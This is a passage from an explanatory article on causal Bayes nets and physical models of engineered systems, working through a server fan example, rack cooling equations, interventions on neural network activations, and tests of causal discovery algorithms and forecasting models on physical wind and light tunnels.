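# Causal Bayes nets and physical models of complex artificial systems, and what interventions on them reveal

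## What a causal graph and a physical model say about a machine

Causal Bayes nets and physical models can both be used to predict what a system will do when someone changes part of it. A causal Bayes net is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, with probabilities attached. Computer scientists, statisticians and philosophers developed it from work that the American biologist Sewall Wright published in the 1920s. A physical model is a set of equations, usually describing change over time, like those engineers write for heat, current or motion.

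Causal graphs and physical models both apply to artificial systems such as a server rack, a processor, a cloud service or a neural network. People built these systems and often have complete drawings of them, but a drawing of a million parts does not explain why one request in ten fails. Explaining that requires picking out a few quantities and describing how changing one would change the others. People usually test such an explanation by changing one quantity and observing the others, but the result is easy to misread.

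### A graph with probabilities

Suppose we describe a server with three variables. Load, L, is high or low. Fan speed, F, is fast or slow. E records whether the server makes an error in a given minute. Load affects the fan because a controller speeds it up when the server is busy. Load also affects errors directly, since a busy server drops more requests. The fan affects errors because a slow fan lets the chip get hot, and a hot chip makes more errors. Drawing an arrow from each direct cause to its effect gives L → F, L → E and F → E. A variable's *parents* are its direct causes, and its *descendants* are the variables that can be reached from it by following arrows. No path along the arrows returns to its start, so machines with feedback loops need more than this kind of graph. Whether a cause is direct depends on which variables the graph includes. If we added chip temperature, the fan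 would affect errors only through temperature.

The graph becomes a causal Bayes net when it comes with a probability distribution that satisfies the Markov condition. In the definition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018), the condition requires that once the values of a variable's parents are known, no variable outside its descendants carries further information about it. Suppose a microphone picks up the noise of the fan, and fan speed is the only parent of noise. To someone who already knows the fan speed, the load is no further help in guessing the noise. An equivalent statement is that the probability of any full set of values is a product with one factor per variable:

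P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ | parents of X₁) × … × P(Xₙ | parents of Xₙ)

For the server, the joint distribution is P(L, F, E) = P(L) × P(F | L) × P(E | L, F). The Markov condition holds whenever the outside influences on different variables are independent. It can fail when the modeller leaves out something that acts on two variables, so deleting load from this graph would be a mistake.

Now the numbers. Load is high half the time. The fan runs fast with probability 0.9 under high load and 0.1 under low load. Over 1,000 typical minutes the three factors give these counts:

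| Load | Fan | Minutes | Error rate | Minutes with an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Fast | 450 | 0.20 | 90 |
| High | Slow | 50 | 0.40 | 20 |
| Low | Fast | 50 | 0.02 | 1 |
| Low | Slow | 450 | 0.04 | 18 |

### Watching the fan and forcing it

The log contains 91 errors in 500 fast-fan minutes (18.2%) and 38 errors in 500 slow-fan minutes (7.6%). If an operator concludes from this that the fast fan causes errors and slows it down, errors will rise, because at either load the fast fan halves the error rate. Load is a *confounder* because high load both speeds up the fan and makes errors more common, so fast fans and errors occur together even though the fan doesn't cause the errors.

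To compute what would happen if someone took hold of the fan, it helps to write the server as a *structural causal model*, which has one assignment per variable:

L := U₁
F := f(L, U₂)
E := g(L, F, U₃)

The U terms are outside noise. The sign := means that the left side gets its value from the right side and never the other way round. The intervention do(F = fast) replaces the second assignment by the constant "fast" and leaves the other two alone. On the graph, the arrow from load into the fan disappears. In the product, the factor P(F | L) drops out, which leaves P(L) × P(E | L, F = fast). Adding up over the two loads gives the adjustment formula:

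P(E | do(F = f)) = Σₗ P(E | F = f, L = l) × P(L = l)

With the fan forced fast, the error rate is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.11. With the fan forced slow, it is 0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.22. This reverses the order in the log, where the error rate is higher when the fan is fast.

The observed figures come from the same sum with different weights. P(E | F = fast) is 0.9 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.182, and P(E | F = slow) is 0.1 × 0.40 + 0.9 × 0.04 = 0.076. We weight the loads by P(L | F) here because seeing a fast fan is evidence that the load is high, but forcing the fan gives no evidence about the load, so the weights then stay at one half each.

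The 11% and 22% figures come from the log and the graph, without any intervention on the fan, so they are reliable only if the graph is correct. If a warm room also speeds up the fan and causes errors independently of the fan, adjusting for load removes only part of the confounding.

The *back-door criterion* is the general test for whether a set of variables is sufficient to adjust for. To find the effect of X on Y, the set must contain no descendant of X, and it must block every path between X and Y that has an arrow pointing into X. A set blocks a path if it contains a variable on the path where two arrows do not meet head to head. It also blocks a path if two arrows meet head to head at a variable on it and the set contains neither that variable nor any of its descendants. For the server, the only path to block is F ← L → E, and adjusting for load blocks it. Adjusting for chip temperature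 would be a mistake, since the fan works by changing it.

### Which way the arrow points

Without further assumptions, no amount of logging load and fan speed alone can show the operator which one drives the other. Suppose load drives the fan. Load is high with probability 0.5, and the fan is fast with probability 0.9 when load is high and 0.1 when load is low. Now suppose the fan drives the load. The fan is fast with probability 0.5, and load is high with probability 0.9 when the fan is fast and 0.1 when it is slow. Both models give 450, 50, 50 and 450 minutes in the four cells. The same problem arises for any two variables X and Y, because their joint distribution factors both as P(X) × P(Y | X) and as P(Y) × P(X | Y), so it fits both X → Y and Y → X. Forcing the fan to run fast distinguishes the two models, because load is then high half the time under the first and 90% of the time under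 the second.

The same thing happens in digital logic with no probability involved. One circuit computes P as "A or B" with an OR gate, then inverts P to get Q. Another computes Q as "neither A nor B" with a NOR gate, then inverts Q to get P. The two circuits have identical truth tables, but grounding wire P sets Q to 1 in the first and leaves Q at the value determined by A and B in the second.

With three variables the log helps a little more. The chains X → Y → Z and X ← Y ← Z and the fork X ← Y → Z all imply the same thing, that X and Z are related until one knows Y. Graphs that imply the same independences are *Markov equivalent*, and independence tests on observational data cannot choose among them. The arrangement X → Y ← Z leaves a different trace, since X and Z are then unrelated until one knows Y. (The Stanford entry also describes special cases, such as linear equations with noise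 that does not follow a bell curve, in which the shape of the data does fix the direction.)

Inferring even this much from data requires an assumption beyond the Markov condition. Papineau (2025) describes causal inference as resting on two bridge principles, one from correlation to causal connection and the other from the absence of correlation to the absence of causal connection. The second is *faithfulness*, the assumption that variables are independent only when the graph's structure implies it, never because two effects happen to cancel.

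Changing only the error rates under high load, to 0.02 with a fast fan and 0.20 with a slow one, is enough to make load's effects on errors cancel. Errors then occur in 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 3.8% of high-load minutes and in 0.1 × 0.02 + 0.9 × 0.04 = 3.8% of low-load minutes. Load and errors are now independent, although high load still makes errors five times as likely when the fan is slow. An investigator who trusts faithfulness will find that load and errors are unrelated overall but related once the fan speed is known, and will draw L → F ← E. This graph has errors driving the fan, when in fact the fan affects errors.

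Faithfulness is harder to justify for machines than for, say, survey data. For linear models, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a proof that the parameter values that cancel exactly have measure zero, so parameters drawn at random would practically never have those values. It treats faithfulness as a rule for choosing between graphs, which favors one that implies an independence over one that merely permits it. But an engineer tunes a fan controller so that load will not matter, and a working controller therefore cancels the effect of load exactly or almost exactly.

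### Three questions about one server

We have so far used the example for two kinds of question. The first is what goes with what, and we found that errors go with fast fans. The second is what happens if we act, and we found that forcing the fan to run fast brings errors down to 11%. A third kind is what would have happened otherwise, given everything that happened in this particular case. The computer scientist Judea Pearl arranged these as a hierarchy of association, intervention and counterfactual. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) matches a type of model to each level: an ordinary Bayes net, whose arrows need not mean causation, for association, a causal Bayes net for intervention, and a structural causal model for counterfactuals. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) points out that interventional questions are usually about the future, while counterfactual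 ones are about an event that is already over.

Suppose that in one particular minute load was high, the fan was slow and the server made an error. To estimate the chance that a fast fan would have prevented the error, we need to use the evidence that this minute did produce one. A fast fan at high load gives errors 20% of the time, but concluding from this rate alone that prevention had an 80% chance ignores that evidence.

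The correct procedure is to update the probabilities of the noise terms using what happened, replace the assignment for the fan, and then recompute. This requires the full assignment for errors, including its noise term, and the probabilities in the table do not determine that assignment. Suppose the noise term U₃ is a random number between 0 and 1. In one model, a high-load minute has an error when U₃ is below 0.4 with a slow fan and below 0.2 with a fast one. Since the error occurred with a slow fan, U₃ was below 0.4. Half of that range lies below 0.2, so a fast fan would have prevented the error with probability 50%. In another model, the slow-fan rule is the same, but errors with a fast fan occur when U₃ is above 0.8, so a fast fan would certainly have prevented this error.

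The two models share a graph and agree on every observation and every intervention in the example. The causal Bayes net can only give a range, from 50% to 100%. Attributing a particular outage to a particular setting requires information about the mechanism that logs and repeated experiments of this kind don't contain.

### One heating equation

Mechanism is what a physical model is made of. For a liquid-cooled rack of AI processors, Sunkara (2026), in *Job Class Thermal Intent Aware Liquid Cooling Allocation for AI Data Centers*, uses this equation, here with the heat capacity moved to the left:

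C × dT/dt = Q − (T − Tₐ)/R − γ × m × (T − Tᵢₙ)

T is the temperature of the rack, and dT/dt is the rate at which it changes. Q is the heat from the chips. The second term is the heat that leaks through a thermal resistance R into a room at temperature Tₐ. The third is the heat that coolant carries away, where Tᵢₙ is the coolant's temperature on arrival and m is its flow in kilograms per second. Sunkara uses C = 12,000 joules per kelvin, R = 0.08 kelvin per watt, γ = 4,200 watts per kelvin for each kilogram per second, and Tᵢₙ = 27 °C.

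With eight chips at 400 watts each, a room at 22 °C and a flow of 0.03 kg/s, setting dT/dt to zero gives a settling temperature of 49.7 °C for the rack. The equation also shows that the gap to that temperature shrinks by 63% every 87 seconds. Doubling the flow lowers the settling temperature to 38.9 °C, and the rack settles nearly twice as fast. If the pump fails and m drops to zero, the rack's temperature rises toward 278 °C. After about two minutes it passes 78 °C, the limit at which Sunkara's simulated processors slow down.

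The arrows of the fan graph contain none of this. A modeller can attach times to a graph's variables, but the arrows don't give rates. Each term in the equation must come out in watts, so a modeller who forgets a factor may notice the mistake. The equation also comes with constraints. In Sunkara's plant, each rack's valve passes at most 0.35 kg/s, and six racks share a pump that delivers 1.8 kg/s. If five valves are fully open, the sixth rack can get at most 0.05 kg/s, however far its controller opens the valve.

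Timing alone can determine whether a machine works. Sunkara's conventional controller takes 40 seconds to move a valve, but the heat from a new inference job (a trained model answering requests) arrives within about two seconds. In 120 paired simulations, sending the valves an advance signal from the job scheduler cut the share of time above 78 °C from 44.7% to 19.5%, but raised a measure of pumping effort by about 25%.

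The graph adds an explicit rule for interventions. The heating equation is just as true algebraically with Q alone on the left, and the algebra does not rule out the inference that warming the rack with a blower would raise the power of the chips. Writing the equation as an assignment does rule it out. Physicists mostly manage without the notation because they know which quantities affect which. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) goes further and holds that one can read the causal structure off a system of differential equations, with a structural causal model as a coarser summary of that system. *Beyond Directed Acyclic Graphs* (2026) more cautiously holds that many models of change over time are causal by construction, but that equations for equilibrium or for constraints may have no unique causal direction.

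Under the rule, a modeller must also decide where an intervention enters the model. *HeatCache* (Lu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) models a water-cooled processor that runs a language model, and notes that the thermal resistance between radiator and air depends on fan speed. A modeller who treats that resistance as a constant will wrongly predict that running the fan faster has no effect, even if the equation fits the data used to estimate the constant.

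A table in *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021) puts physical models, which can predict under intervention and answer counterfactuals, at the top, causal models in the middle and statistical models at the bottom, though statistical models are easy to learn from data. The ranking assumes that each model is correct, and a correct model is hard to build. *Thermal Prediction for Efficient Energy Management of Clouds using Machine Learning* (2020) compared a one-line heating model with a model learned from data centre logs. The heating model used fixed, textbook-style values for resistance and heat capacity, and its predictions of processor temperature were off by 9.33 °C on average, compared with 2.38 °C for the learned model. But three machines had been almost idle during data collection, and the models learned for them predicted implausible temperatures when a scheduler proposed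 giving them real work, an intervention that the data didn't cover.

A single model can also combine the two kinds. *Physics-constrained differentiable causal discovery of constitutive mechanisms through boundary value problems* (2026) represents the law governing how a material responds to load as a structural causal model. Some of the model's assignments come from physics, and the rest have to come from tests.

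### A machine whose every value can be overwritten

A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through a long series of arithmetic steps, with constants that training has set. The steps come in *layers*, each of which takes numbers from earlier ones and computes new numbers, the *activations*. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) writes out a small one:

H₁ = f₁(X), H₂ = f₂(H₁), Y = f₃(H₂)

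A network with input X, lists of activations H₁ and H₂, and output Y is already a structural causal model. Its causal graph is the network's computation graph. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes this framing as standard among researchers who study the insides of networks. These researchers can read and overwrite any activation during a run. Setting an activation to zero is an intervention (a form of *ablation*), and so is replacing it with the value it took on a different input (*activation patching*).

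The network is much easier to study than the server. We can force H₂ directly, so we don't need the adjustment formula to estimate what forcing it would do. Nothing inside the network is random once the input is fixed, so we can also answer the counterfactual question exactly, where for the fan we could only give a range. We do this by running the same input again with one activation changed.

Most current language models are *transformers*. A transformer splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and starts each token off as a list of numbers, its embedding. Each layer then has two parts. Attention moves information from one token's position to another's, and a second part, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, works on each position separately. Neither part replaces what was there before. Each reads the list and adds its result to it, and Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021),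 in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the *residual stream*. In large models it can hold tens of thousands of numbers per token. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give the sum after layer ℓ, leaving out a rescaling step, as:

h_ℓ = h₀ + Σₖ (Attnₖ + MLPₖ), for k from 1 to ℓ

Here h₀ is the embedding, and each later term is whatever that component added.

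Although the output is built on a sum, removing a component can also change the terms that later components add. Suppose the stream is a single number. The embedding is 2, component A adds 3 to make 5, and component B adds half of its input, 2.5, for a total of 7.5. If A's contribution is set to zero, B's input is 2, so B adds 1 and the total is 3. The total falls by 4.5, of which 3 is A's contribution and 1.5 is the drop in B's. The intervention leaves B's rule unchanged, as the definition of do requires, but B's value changes because its input does.

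## Choosing the variables and drawing the arrows

The server example took its three variables and three arrows as given. Someone who models a real machine has to pick the variables from hundreds of candidates and justify each arrow. A mistake in either step can make the predicted effects of interventions wrong, however much data there is. The justification for an arrow can come from the machine's design, from equations or from data, but each of these sources is incomplete.

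### What makes a usable variable

A variable is usable if we can measure it, we can set it without also setting the other variables, and its definition does not refer to them.

The last condition is the easiest to break by accident. Suppose the operator adds counts of requests, failed requests and successful requests to the server graph. Requests are the sum of failures and successes, so nobcan raise failures while holding the other two counts fixed. This means do(failures = 10) has no clear meaning until the operator says which of the other counts will change with it. An arrow from failures to requests would represent arithmetic, not a mechanism. *Beyond Directed Acyclic Graphs* calls relations like this accounting identities, and treats solving them for one term as bookkeeping. Dropping one of the three counts fixes the problem.

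Two machines built for testing causal methods illustrate the other conditions. *The Causal Chambers* (Gamella, Peters and Bühlmann, 2024) describes a wind tunnel and a light tunnel. Both are simple but not trivial physical systems, and a small onboard computer controls each one. In the wind tunnel, one fan blows air in and another blows it out, a motorized hatch opens an extra hole at the back, and barometers measure the pressure. The experimenter sets each fan's *load*, a number from 0 to 1 that controls how hard its motor works.

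A fan's load is a better variable to intervene on than its speed, because only the load can be set separately for each fan. The air that one fan moves makes it easier or harder for the other to turn, so raising the intake fan's speed through its load also changes the exhaust fan's speed. A graph can still include both speeds as effects.

Measurement has a trap of its own, because a reading and the quantity behind it are different variables. When the load drops to zero, the fan's speed sensor stops sending a signal, and the log repeats the last speed it measured while the fan coasts to a halt. The speed of the fan drives the air pressure, but overwriting the speed *reading* does nothing to the air. The chambers' graphs therefore have arrows from load to the speed reading and from load to the pressure reading, and none from the speed reading to the pressure reading. (Readings do act as causes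 in a mode where the computer adjusts the fans to hold the pressure steady.)

The designers of these machines built in some of the independence between variables. For example, a setting called the oversampling rate determines how many raw readings the computer averages into one measurement. Averaging eight readings would normally take longer than averaging one, so changing the setting would also change the timing. To prevent this, the computer always takes eight readings and discards the ones it doesn't need. Most machines aren't designed this way, so a modeller has to find out what else each setting affects.

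### What a design shows

We can draw many arrows from a diagram of the system without collecting any data. For example, the wind tunnel has a loudspeaker whose circuit contains two adjustable resistors, one after the other. The circuit diagram shows that the first resistor affects the signal at both measuring points in the circuit and the loudness at a microphone, while the second affects only the signal at the later measuring point.

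However, a diagram includes only the kind of influence it was made to show. In the wind tunnel, the load on the intake fan slightly changes the current that the exhaust fan draws, because the two share a power supply. A diagram of the airflow would not include this effect.

A design also shows which variables *can* affect which others, but usually far fewer of these effects occur in a given task. Suppose a program looks for an answer in a cache and queries a database only if the cache has none. A graph drawn from its code would have an arrow from database delay to response time, but slowing the database doesn't change the response time when the cache has the answer.

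For a neural network the gap is much wider. A transformer with 12 layers has 24 components, counting the attention and MLP in each layer separately, and each component can affect all later ones through the residual stream. That makes 24 × 23 / 2 = 276 possible arrows. The code is the same whether the network is completing a date or translating a sentence, so we can't tell from the code which of the 276 arrows matter for either task.

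The arrows that a design rules out are often more informative than the arrows it allows. Omitting an arrow is a strong claim, because it means that no change in one variable will directly affect the other, and data rarely establish this. A transformer's code does establish it for some pairs of variables, since no component can affect an earlier one within a single pass.

### Laws that have no arrow

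Many physical laws don't specify which way the arrows between their variables should point. Ohm's law says that voltage equals current times resistance, V = I × R. A 5-ohm resistor connected to a source that holds the voltage at 10 volts carries a current of 2 amperes. Doubling the resistance halves the current to 1 ampere and leaves the voltage unchanged. If the same 5-ohm resistor is instead connected to a source that holds the current at 2 amperes, the voltage is again 10 volts, so all the measurements match those from the first circuit. But doubling the resistance now doubles the voltage to 20 volts and leaves the current unchanged.

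So the same intervention has different effects in the two circuits, even though both obey the same law and start from the same values. The arrows run from voltage and resistance to current in the first circuit, and from current and resistance to voltage in the second. The power source determines which arrows are right, but it doesn't appear in the law.

The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, has the same property with more variables. P is pressure, V is volume, n is the amount of gas, T is temperature and R is a constant. Suppose one mole of gas at 300 kelvin fills 24.9 litres at 100 kilopascals, and someone heats it to 330 kelvin. In a rigid tank, the pressure rises to 110 kilopascals. Under a piston that slides freely against a constant outside pressure, the volume grows to 27.4 litres instead.

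A modeller has to draw the arrows of an ordinary causal graph before anyone asks about an intervention, which means choosing between the tank and the piston. In *Beyond Directed Acyclic Graphs*, the materials scientist Sergei Kalinin proposes storing a law like the gas law without arrows and adding them only when someone intervenes. Kalinin calls the stored law a *causal zero*. It consists of a set of variables; an equation φ = 0 that relates them (here φ = PV − nRT); a list of *drivers*, the variables that someone may set from outside; and a list of *targets*, the variables that one may solve the equation for.

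An intervention must then name one of each. Kalinin writes do_z(X_d = x; X_t), where z is the law, X_d the driver and X_t the target. It works in four steps:

1. Take the law out of the store of undirected constraints.
2. Fix the driver at x.
3. Draw an arrow into the target from every other variable in the law.
4. Add the assignment that results from solving the equation for the target.

For the rigid tank, do_z(T = 330; P) produces P := nRT/V. For the piston, do_z(T = 330; V) produces V := nRT/P. The model is then an ordinary structural causal model, and the usual rules for interventions apply.

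The target must be specified because one equation can determine only one unknown. If the experimenter specifies only the temperature, both pressure and volume can change, and the law alone doesn't determine how much each one changes. Kalinin acknowledges that an earlier version of the proposal left out the target and was ill-posed for any law with more than two variables.

Orienting the law this way also requires that the equation be solvable for the target near the values in question, and that the imposed values be compatible with the rest of the model. The new arrows must not create a loop. Suppose the current through a resistor heats it, and the heat raises its resistance. If we solve Ohm's law for the current, the new arrow from resistance to current completes a loop, and we need the separate methods for feedback.

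The list of targets is the weak point, because the algebra can't supply it. Kalinin's formal definition admits any variable for which the equation can be solved. But in discussing particular laws, Kalinin adds that the total in a conservation law is often not a permitted target, even though an equation of the form "total = sum of parts" can always be solved for the total. Similarly, an engineer can solve Newton's F = ma for the force that would give a desired acceleration, but as Kalinin points out, this is a design calculation and doesn't make acceleration a cause of force. The modeller still has to know whether the gas is in a tank or under a piston, and the notation ensures that this knowledge is written into the model.

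Kalinin names the *causal constraints models* of Tineke Blom, Stephan Bongers and Joris Mooij as the closest rival. These also store a law without a direction, together with a list of the interventions under which it holds. If someone fixes pressure, volume, amount and temperature at values that violate the gas law, such a model has no solution. Kalinin adds the step that turns the law into an assignment for a named target, and describes the advance over earlier work as "narrow but real". Herbert Simon's much older method of causal ordering likewise gives the same law different directions depending on which variables are set from outside.

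Judea Pearl had objected to an earlier idea of this kind that no new device is needed, because a law without arrows just marks a model that isn't detailed enough. At a deeper level every mechanism has a direction. Kalinin accepts this and identifies the deeper level with equations of change over time. For a gas at a given volume and temperature, the equation is

dP/dt = α × (nRT/V − P)

where α sets how fast the pressure adjusts. Once the pressure stops changing, the bracket is zero and the gas law is what remains. The reply works for the tank, but the equation already makes pressure the variable that moves. A free piston would need an equation for the volume. So at the deeper level, too, the direction comes from the apparatus.

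An experimenter who doesn't know the apparatus can sometimes tell the two kinds of relation apart by changing the supposed effect. Forcing a server's fan to slow down doesn't change the server's load, because the arrow runs only from load to fan speed. With a law that has no arrow, changing either variable can change the other. Kalinin suggests using this reversibility to find such laws in data, and lists learning them as an open problem. A feedback loop between two variables would pass the same test, so reversibility alone doesn't establish which kind of relation it is.

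### Two machines with known graphs

When neither the design nor the equations determine the arrows, the remaining option is to infer them from data, which is called *causal discovery*. It is hard to judge how well this works because people most need it when nobody knows the right answer. Researchers usually test their algorithms on simulated data, but Gamella and colleagues built the chambers to test them on physical measurements, with a graph to compare the results against.

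The wind tunnel records 32 variables, 21 of which the experimenter can set. The light tunnel has a lamp with red, green and blue LEDs at one end and two polarizing filters that motors can rotate. Three sensors measure infrared and visible light before, between and after the filters, and each sensor has two much dimmer LEDs beside it. The light tunnel has 41 numerical variables, 32 of which the experimenter can set, and an optional camera. Many of the settings, such as exposure time, belong to the sensors.

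Gamella and colleagues justified every arrow in their known graphs from the construction of the machine and the physics involved, then checked each one with a randomized experiment. They define an arrow from X to Y to mean that two settings of the variables other than Y, differing only in X, can lead to different distributions of Y some time later. Because everything else stays fixed, this tests for a direct effect, meaning one that doesn't pass through any other variable on the list.

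To check an arrow, the computer chose one of the two settings at random with equal probability, waited a random time of up to a second, applied the setting, waited again and measured Y. After many repetitions, a statistical test compared the measurements under the two settings. The random choice and timing protect against anything that drifts during the experiment, such as the room's temperature.

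All 57 arrows of the light tunnel passed, with p-values below 10⁻¹¹. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if X had no effect.) In the wind tunnel, 41 of 42 arrows had p-values below 0.0001. The exception was the arrow from the exhaust fan's load to the pressure at the intake, with a p-value of 0.082. Gamella and colleagues had tested it on a windy day in Zurich, when the outside pressure fluctuated by about 100 pascals and the effect they were looking for was a few pascals. A different test on the same data gave 0.029. A test chosen after the first has failed provides weak evidence, so the main reason to include this arrow is the tunnel's design.

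Gamella and colleagues tested the arrows they had drawn, but they don't claim that no others exist. A small effect could have gone undetected. The weather is also a confounder, since it moves all the barometers together, and no variable in the list fully captures it. An algorithm that draws an arrow outside the known graph is therefore probably, but not certainly, wrong.

### What three discovery algorithms recovered

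Gamella and colleagues ran three algorithms, each on a subset of the variables. GES (greedy equivalence search) looks for the graph with the best score, which rewards fit to the data and penalizes extra arrows. In this test the score assumed linear effects and bell-curve noise. UT-IGSP combines ordinary data with data from several intervention experiments, and doesn't require the user to specify which variable each experiment changed. PCMCI+ uses time series to test whether one variable is still correlated with the present or past values of another after accounting for the rest.

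They scored each result by *precision*, the share of the algorithm's arrows that are in the known graph, and *recall*, the share of the known arrows that the algorithm drew.

| Algorithm | Data | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GES | 10,000 light-tunnel measurements | 0.55–0.60 | 0.56–0.62 |
| UT-IGSP | The same, plus 1,000 from each intervention experiment | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| PCMCI+ | 10,000 wind-tunnel measurements over time | 0.46 | 0.23 |

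The scores for GES are given as a range because it returned 12 Markov equivalent graphs. Even in the best of these, about four in ten arrows were wrong. UT-IGSP found somewhat more of the true arrows with the help of interventions. But its scores overstate its accuracy, because Gamella and colleagues tried a range of thresholds and reported the pair that agreed best with the known graph, which would be impossible on a machine whose graph is unknown.

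GES and UT-IGSP both found the strong, nearly linear effects of the three lamp colours on the light sensors and on the current the lamp draws. They had trouble with the filters and the small LEDs.

The filters are difficult because their effect is nonlinear. The transmitted light depends on the square of the cosine of the angle between them. At relative angles of −60°, 0° and 60°, it is 0.25, 1 and 0.25 of its maximum, and the best-fitting straight line through those three points is flat. The correlation between either filter's angle and the transmitted light is also exactly zero if the two filters take angles independently and evenly over the same range, although turning one filter can darken the sensor almost completely. Angle and light are still dependent, so faithfulness holds, but a method that tests only for linear relations can't detect the dependence.

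The small LEDs are difficult for a different reason: the lamp's light masks their effect. Suppose that after accounting for the lamp, the remaining noise in a reading has a standard deviation of 100 units, and the LED adds a variation of 1 unit. The correlation is then about 0.01, and in 10,000 measurements chance alone produces correlations of that size. The LEDs' effect on the third sensor becomes visible when the lamp is dim or the filters are nearly at right angles and block most of its light.

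The validation experiments showed the same arrows clearly. The effects of the filters and of the LEDs on the third sensor all had p-values below 10⁻¹¹, because the computer changed one variable and held the others fixed. The validation also started from a specific arrow that the design had suggested, and compared two settings chosen to test it. Intervention alone doesn't explain the difference from UT-IGSP, which had intervention data too.

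PCMCI+ did worst, and Gamella and colleagues compare its performance to random guessing. They trace the mistakes of GES and UT-IGSP to assumptions that don't hold in the light tunnel. They have no such explanation for PCMCI+, since it was designed for the kind of data the wind tunnel produces, and they take its failure as a warning that success on simulated data can make people overconfident. Each algorithm was tested on only one system and one set of measurements, so the scores aren't enough to rank the methods in general. They do show that standard methods can fail even on a small machine with clean sensors. Gamella and colleagues also caution that good results on such a machine wouldn't guarantee success on a bigger one.

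All three algorithms start from a list of variables that someone has already chosen. *Causal representation learning* tries to find the variables too, for example by recovering the lamp's colour settings from raw images. *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (Gamella, 2025) tested leading methods and found that some depend on assumptions about how the hidden variables combine into the raw data that did not hold in the real system. It also reports that most of the methods failed even on a simulated version with a simple data-generating process. For now, a modeller can't rely on an algorithm to choose the variables.

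### Why an accurate forecast can give the wrong effect

The graph is needed even when a model predicts a machine's behaviour accurately, because the difference between the model's predictions under the current setting and a new one may not be the effect of changing the setting.

The light tunnel is a simple example of how this goes wrong. Gamella and colleagues fitted several linear models to predict the infrared reading of the first sensor. One used only the three lamp colours, which are direct causes of the reading. Others used additional readings, such as visible light at the same sensor, and predicted better on data similar to the fitting data. The visible reading helps predict the infrared one because the same lamp affects both. But changing the exposure time for visible light changes the visible reading and not the infrared one. Under interventions of this kind, the models with additional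 readings did worse, and the model with only the causes was the most stable.

Bai (2026), in *Forecasting Associations, Not Interventions*, asks the same question about *time-series foundation models*, which are large models trained on many different series that can continue a new one without further training. Recent ones also accept planned future values of a control, such as a price or a fan load, so users naturally compare forecasts for different plans.

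Bai gives a general reason for distrusting the comparison. A forecaster trained to minimize squared error on observational data will, at its best, return the average outcome among cases where the control *happened* to have the planned value. The difference between two forecasts is then

forecast difference = effect of the intervention + confounding term

The confounding term is guaranteed to be zero only if the information the model uses blocks every back-door path between control and outcome. A perfect forecaster given only the server's fan speed would predict an error rate 10.6 percentage points higher with a fast fan than with a slow one, although forcing the fan to run fast instead of slow lowers the rate by 11 points. The confounding term is therefore 21.6 points, and a better forecaster can't remove it because the forecasts for both fan speeds are already correct.

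Bai tested four existing models (Chronos-2, TiRex-2, TabPFN-TS and TimesFM-2.5) on simulated series in which a third variable affected both the control and the outcome, and on series in which the control was random. When the control had no effect, all four still estimated one on the confounded series, between 0.44 and 0.72 on a scale where a true effect was usually 1. On the randomized series they estimated almost none.

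The models may have erred because they lacked the necessary information, so Bai built pairs of simulated systems in which control and outcome vary together in the same way but the true effects differ, and supplied the future values of the confounder. These values are enough to tell the two systems apart, and ordinary regression recovered the whole difference between the effects. Chronos-2 recovered 75% of it and TiRex-2 recovered 34%.

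A separate benchmark of 12,150 simulated cases shows that a method can forecast outcomes well but identify causal effects poorly. Chronos-2 and TiRex-2 predicted the level of the outcome more accurately than any other method except one that was given the answers. But they got the direction of the effect right in only 68% and 67% of cases, compared with 77% for a plain regression that did not adjust for confounders.

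Bai then turned to the chambers. In the wind tunnel, the control was the load on one fan, the potential confounder was the load on the other, and the outcome was the pressure inside minus the pressure outside. Defining the outcome in terms of two other quantities isn't a problem here because neither appears separately in the model. In the light tunnel, the control was the red setting of the lamp and the outcome was a visible-light reading.

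The computer had changed the fan loads and lamp settings at random, so a regression on all the data gives the true effect, at least as a straight-line average. Each model received only a short stretch of the data at a time, in which two randomly wandering settings often move together by chance, and this imitates confounding. The table gives the average predicted effect as a fraction of the experimentally identified effect, in the most favourable condition, where the models also received the future values of the other setting.

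| Control | Identified effect | Chronos-2 | TiRex-2 | Regression on the same stretch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intake fan load | 16.4 | 0.47 | 0.22 | 0.77 |
| Exhaust fan load | −20.1 | 0.77 | 0.39 | 0.90 |
| Red lamp setting | 1.87 | 0.84 | – | 1.24 |

The forecasting models understated every effect, in one case by a factor of almost five. Part of the understatement in the wind tunnel comes from the short stretches, since regression understated effects there too. A model that understates effects can still be more accurate than regression. When the future load of the exhaust fan was withheld, Chronos-2's typical error for the intake fan was 11.3, while regression's was 34.8 because accidental correlations made its estimates vary widely.

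The models therefore failed differently in the chambers than in the simulations, where they mistook confounding for an effect. In the chambers, their answers hardly changed with the amount of accidental confounding, and they responded too little to the control. Bai describes this as the "unresponsive" pattern from the study's preregistration, which fixed the predictions and thresholds before any of the models ran. The label fits only loosely, because the threshold for that pattern was a response of at most 0.1 and the chamber responses were between about 0.2 and 0.8.

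Bai also records three changes to the preregistered plan. One replaced the main measure of effect before any results came in, because a regression that should have matched the theory exactly did not do so under the old measure. Another added a label for models that were more confounded than the preregistered categories allowed. The last corrected a programming error in the calculation of forecasting accuracy.

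Further training can improve the models. Bai trained Chronos-2 for a few more minutes on 3,000 simulated series in which the control was random, and in simulation this removed about 80% of the difference between its estimates on confounded and randomized series. In the wind tunnel, its response to the intake fan rose from 0.47 to 0.73 of the identified effect. In the light tunnel, its response had been fairly close at 0.84 but overshot to 1.91 after the training. Anyone using such a model to choose a fan load or lamp setting would still need an experiment on that particular machine to find out how far to trust the size of its estimates.

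## Writing a physical model and testing its predictions

The forecasting models misjudged the wind tunnel's fans because they had only patterns in past readings to go on. A physical model starts from the mechanism, so it can cover settings that nobody has tried, provided the same mechanism still operates there. Building and testing one takes five steps:

1. Choose the *state*, meaning the quantities someone must know now to work out what happens next.
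2. Write the rule that turns the present state and settings into the next state, or into a rate of change.
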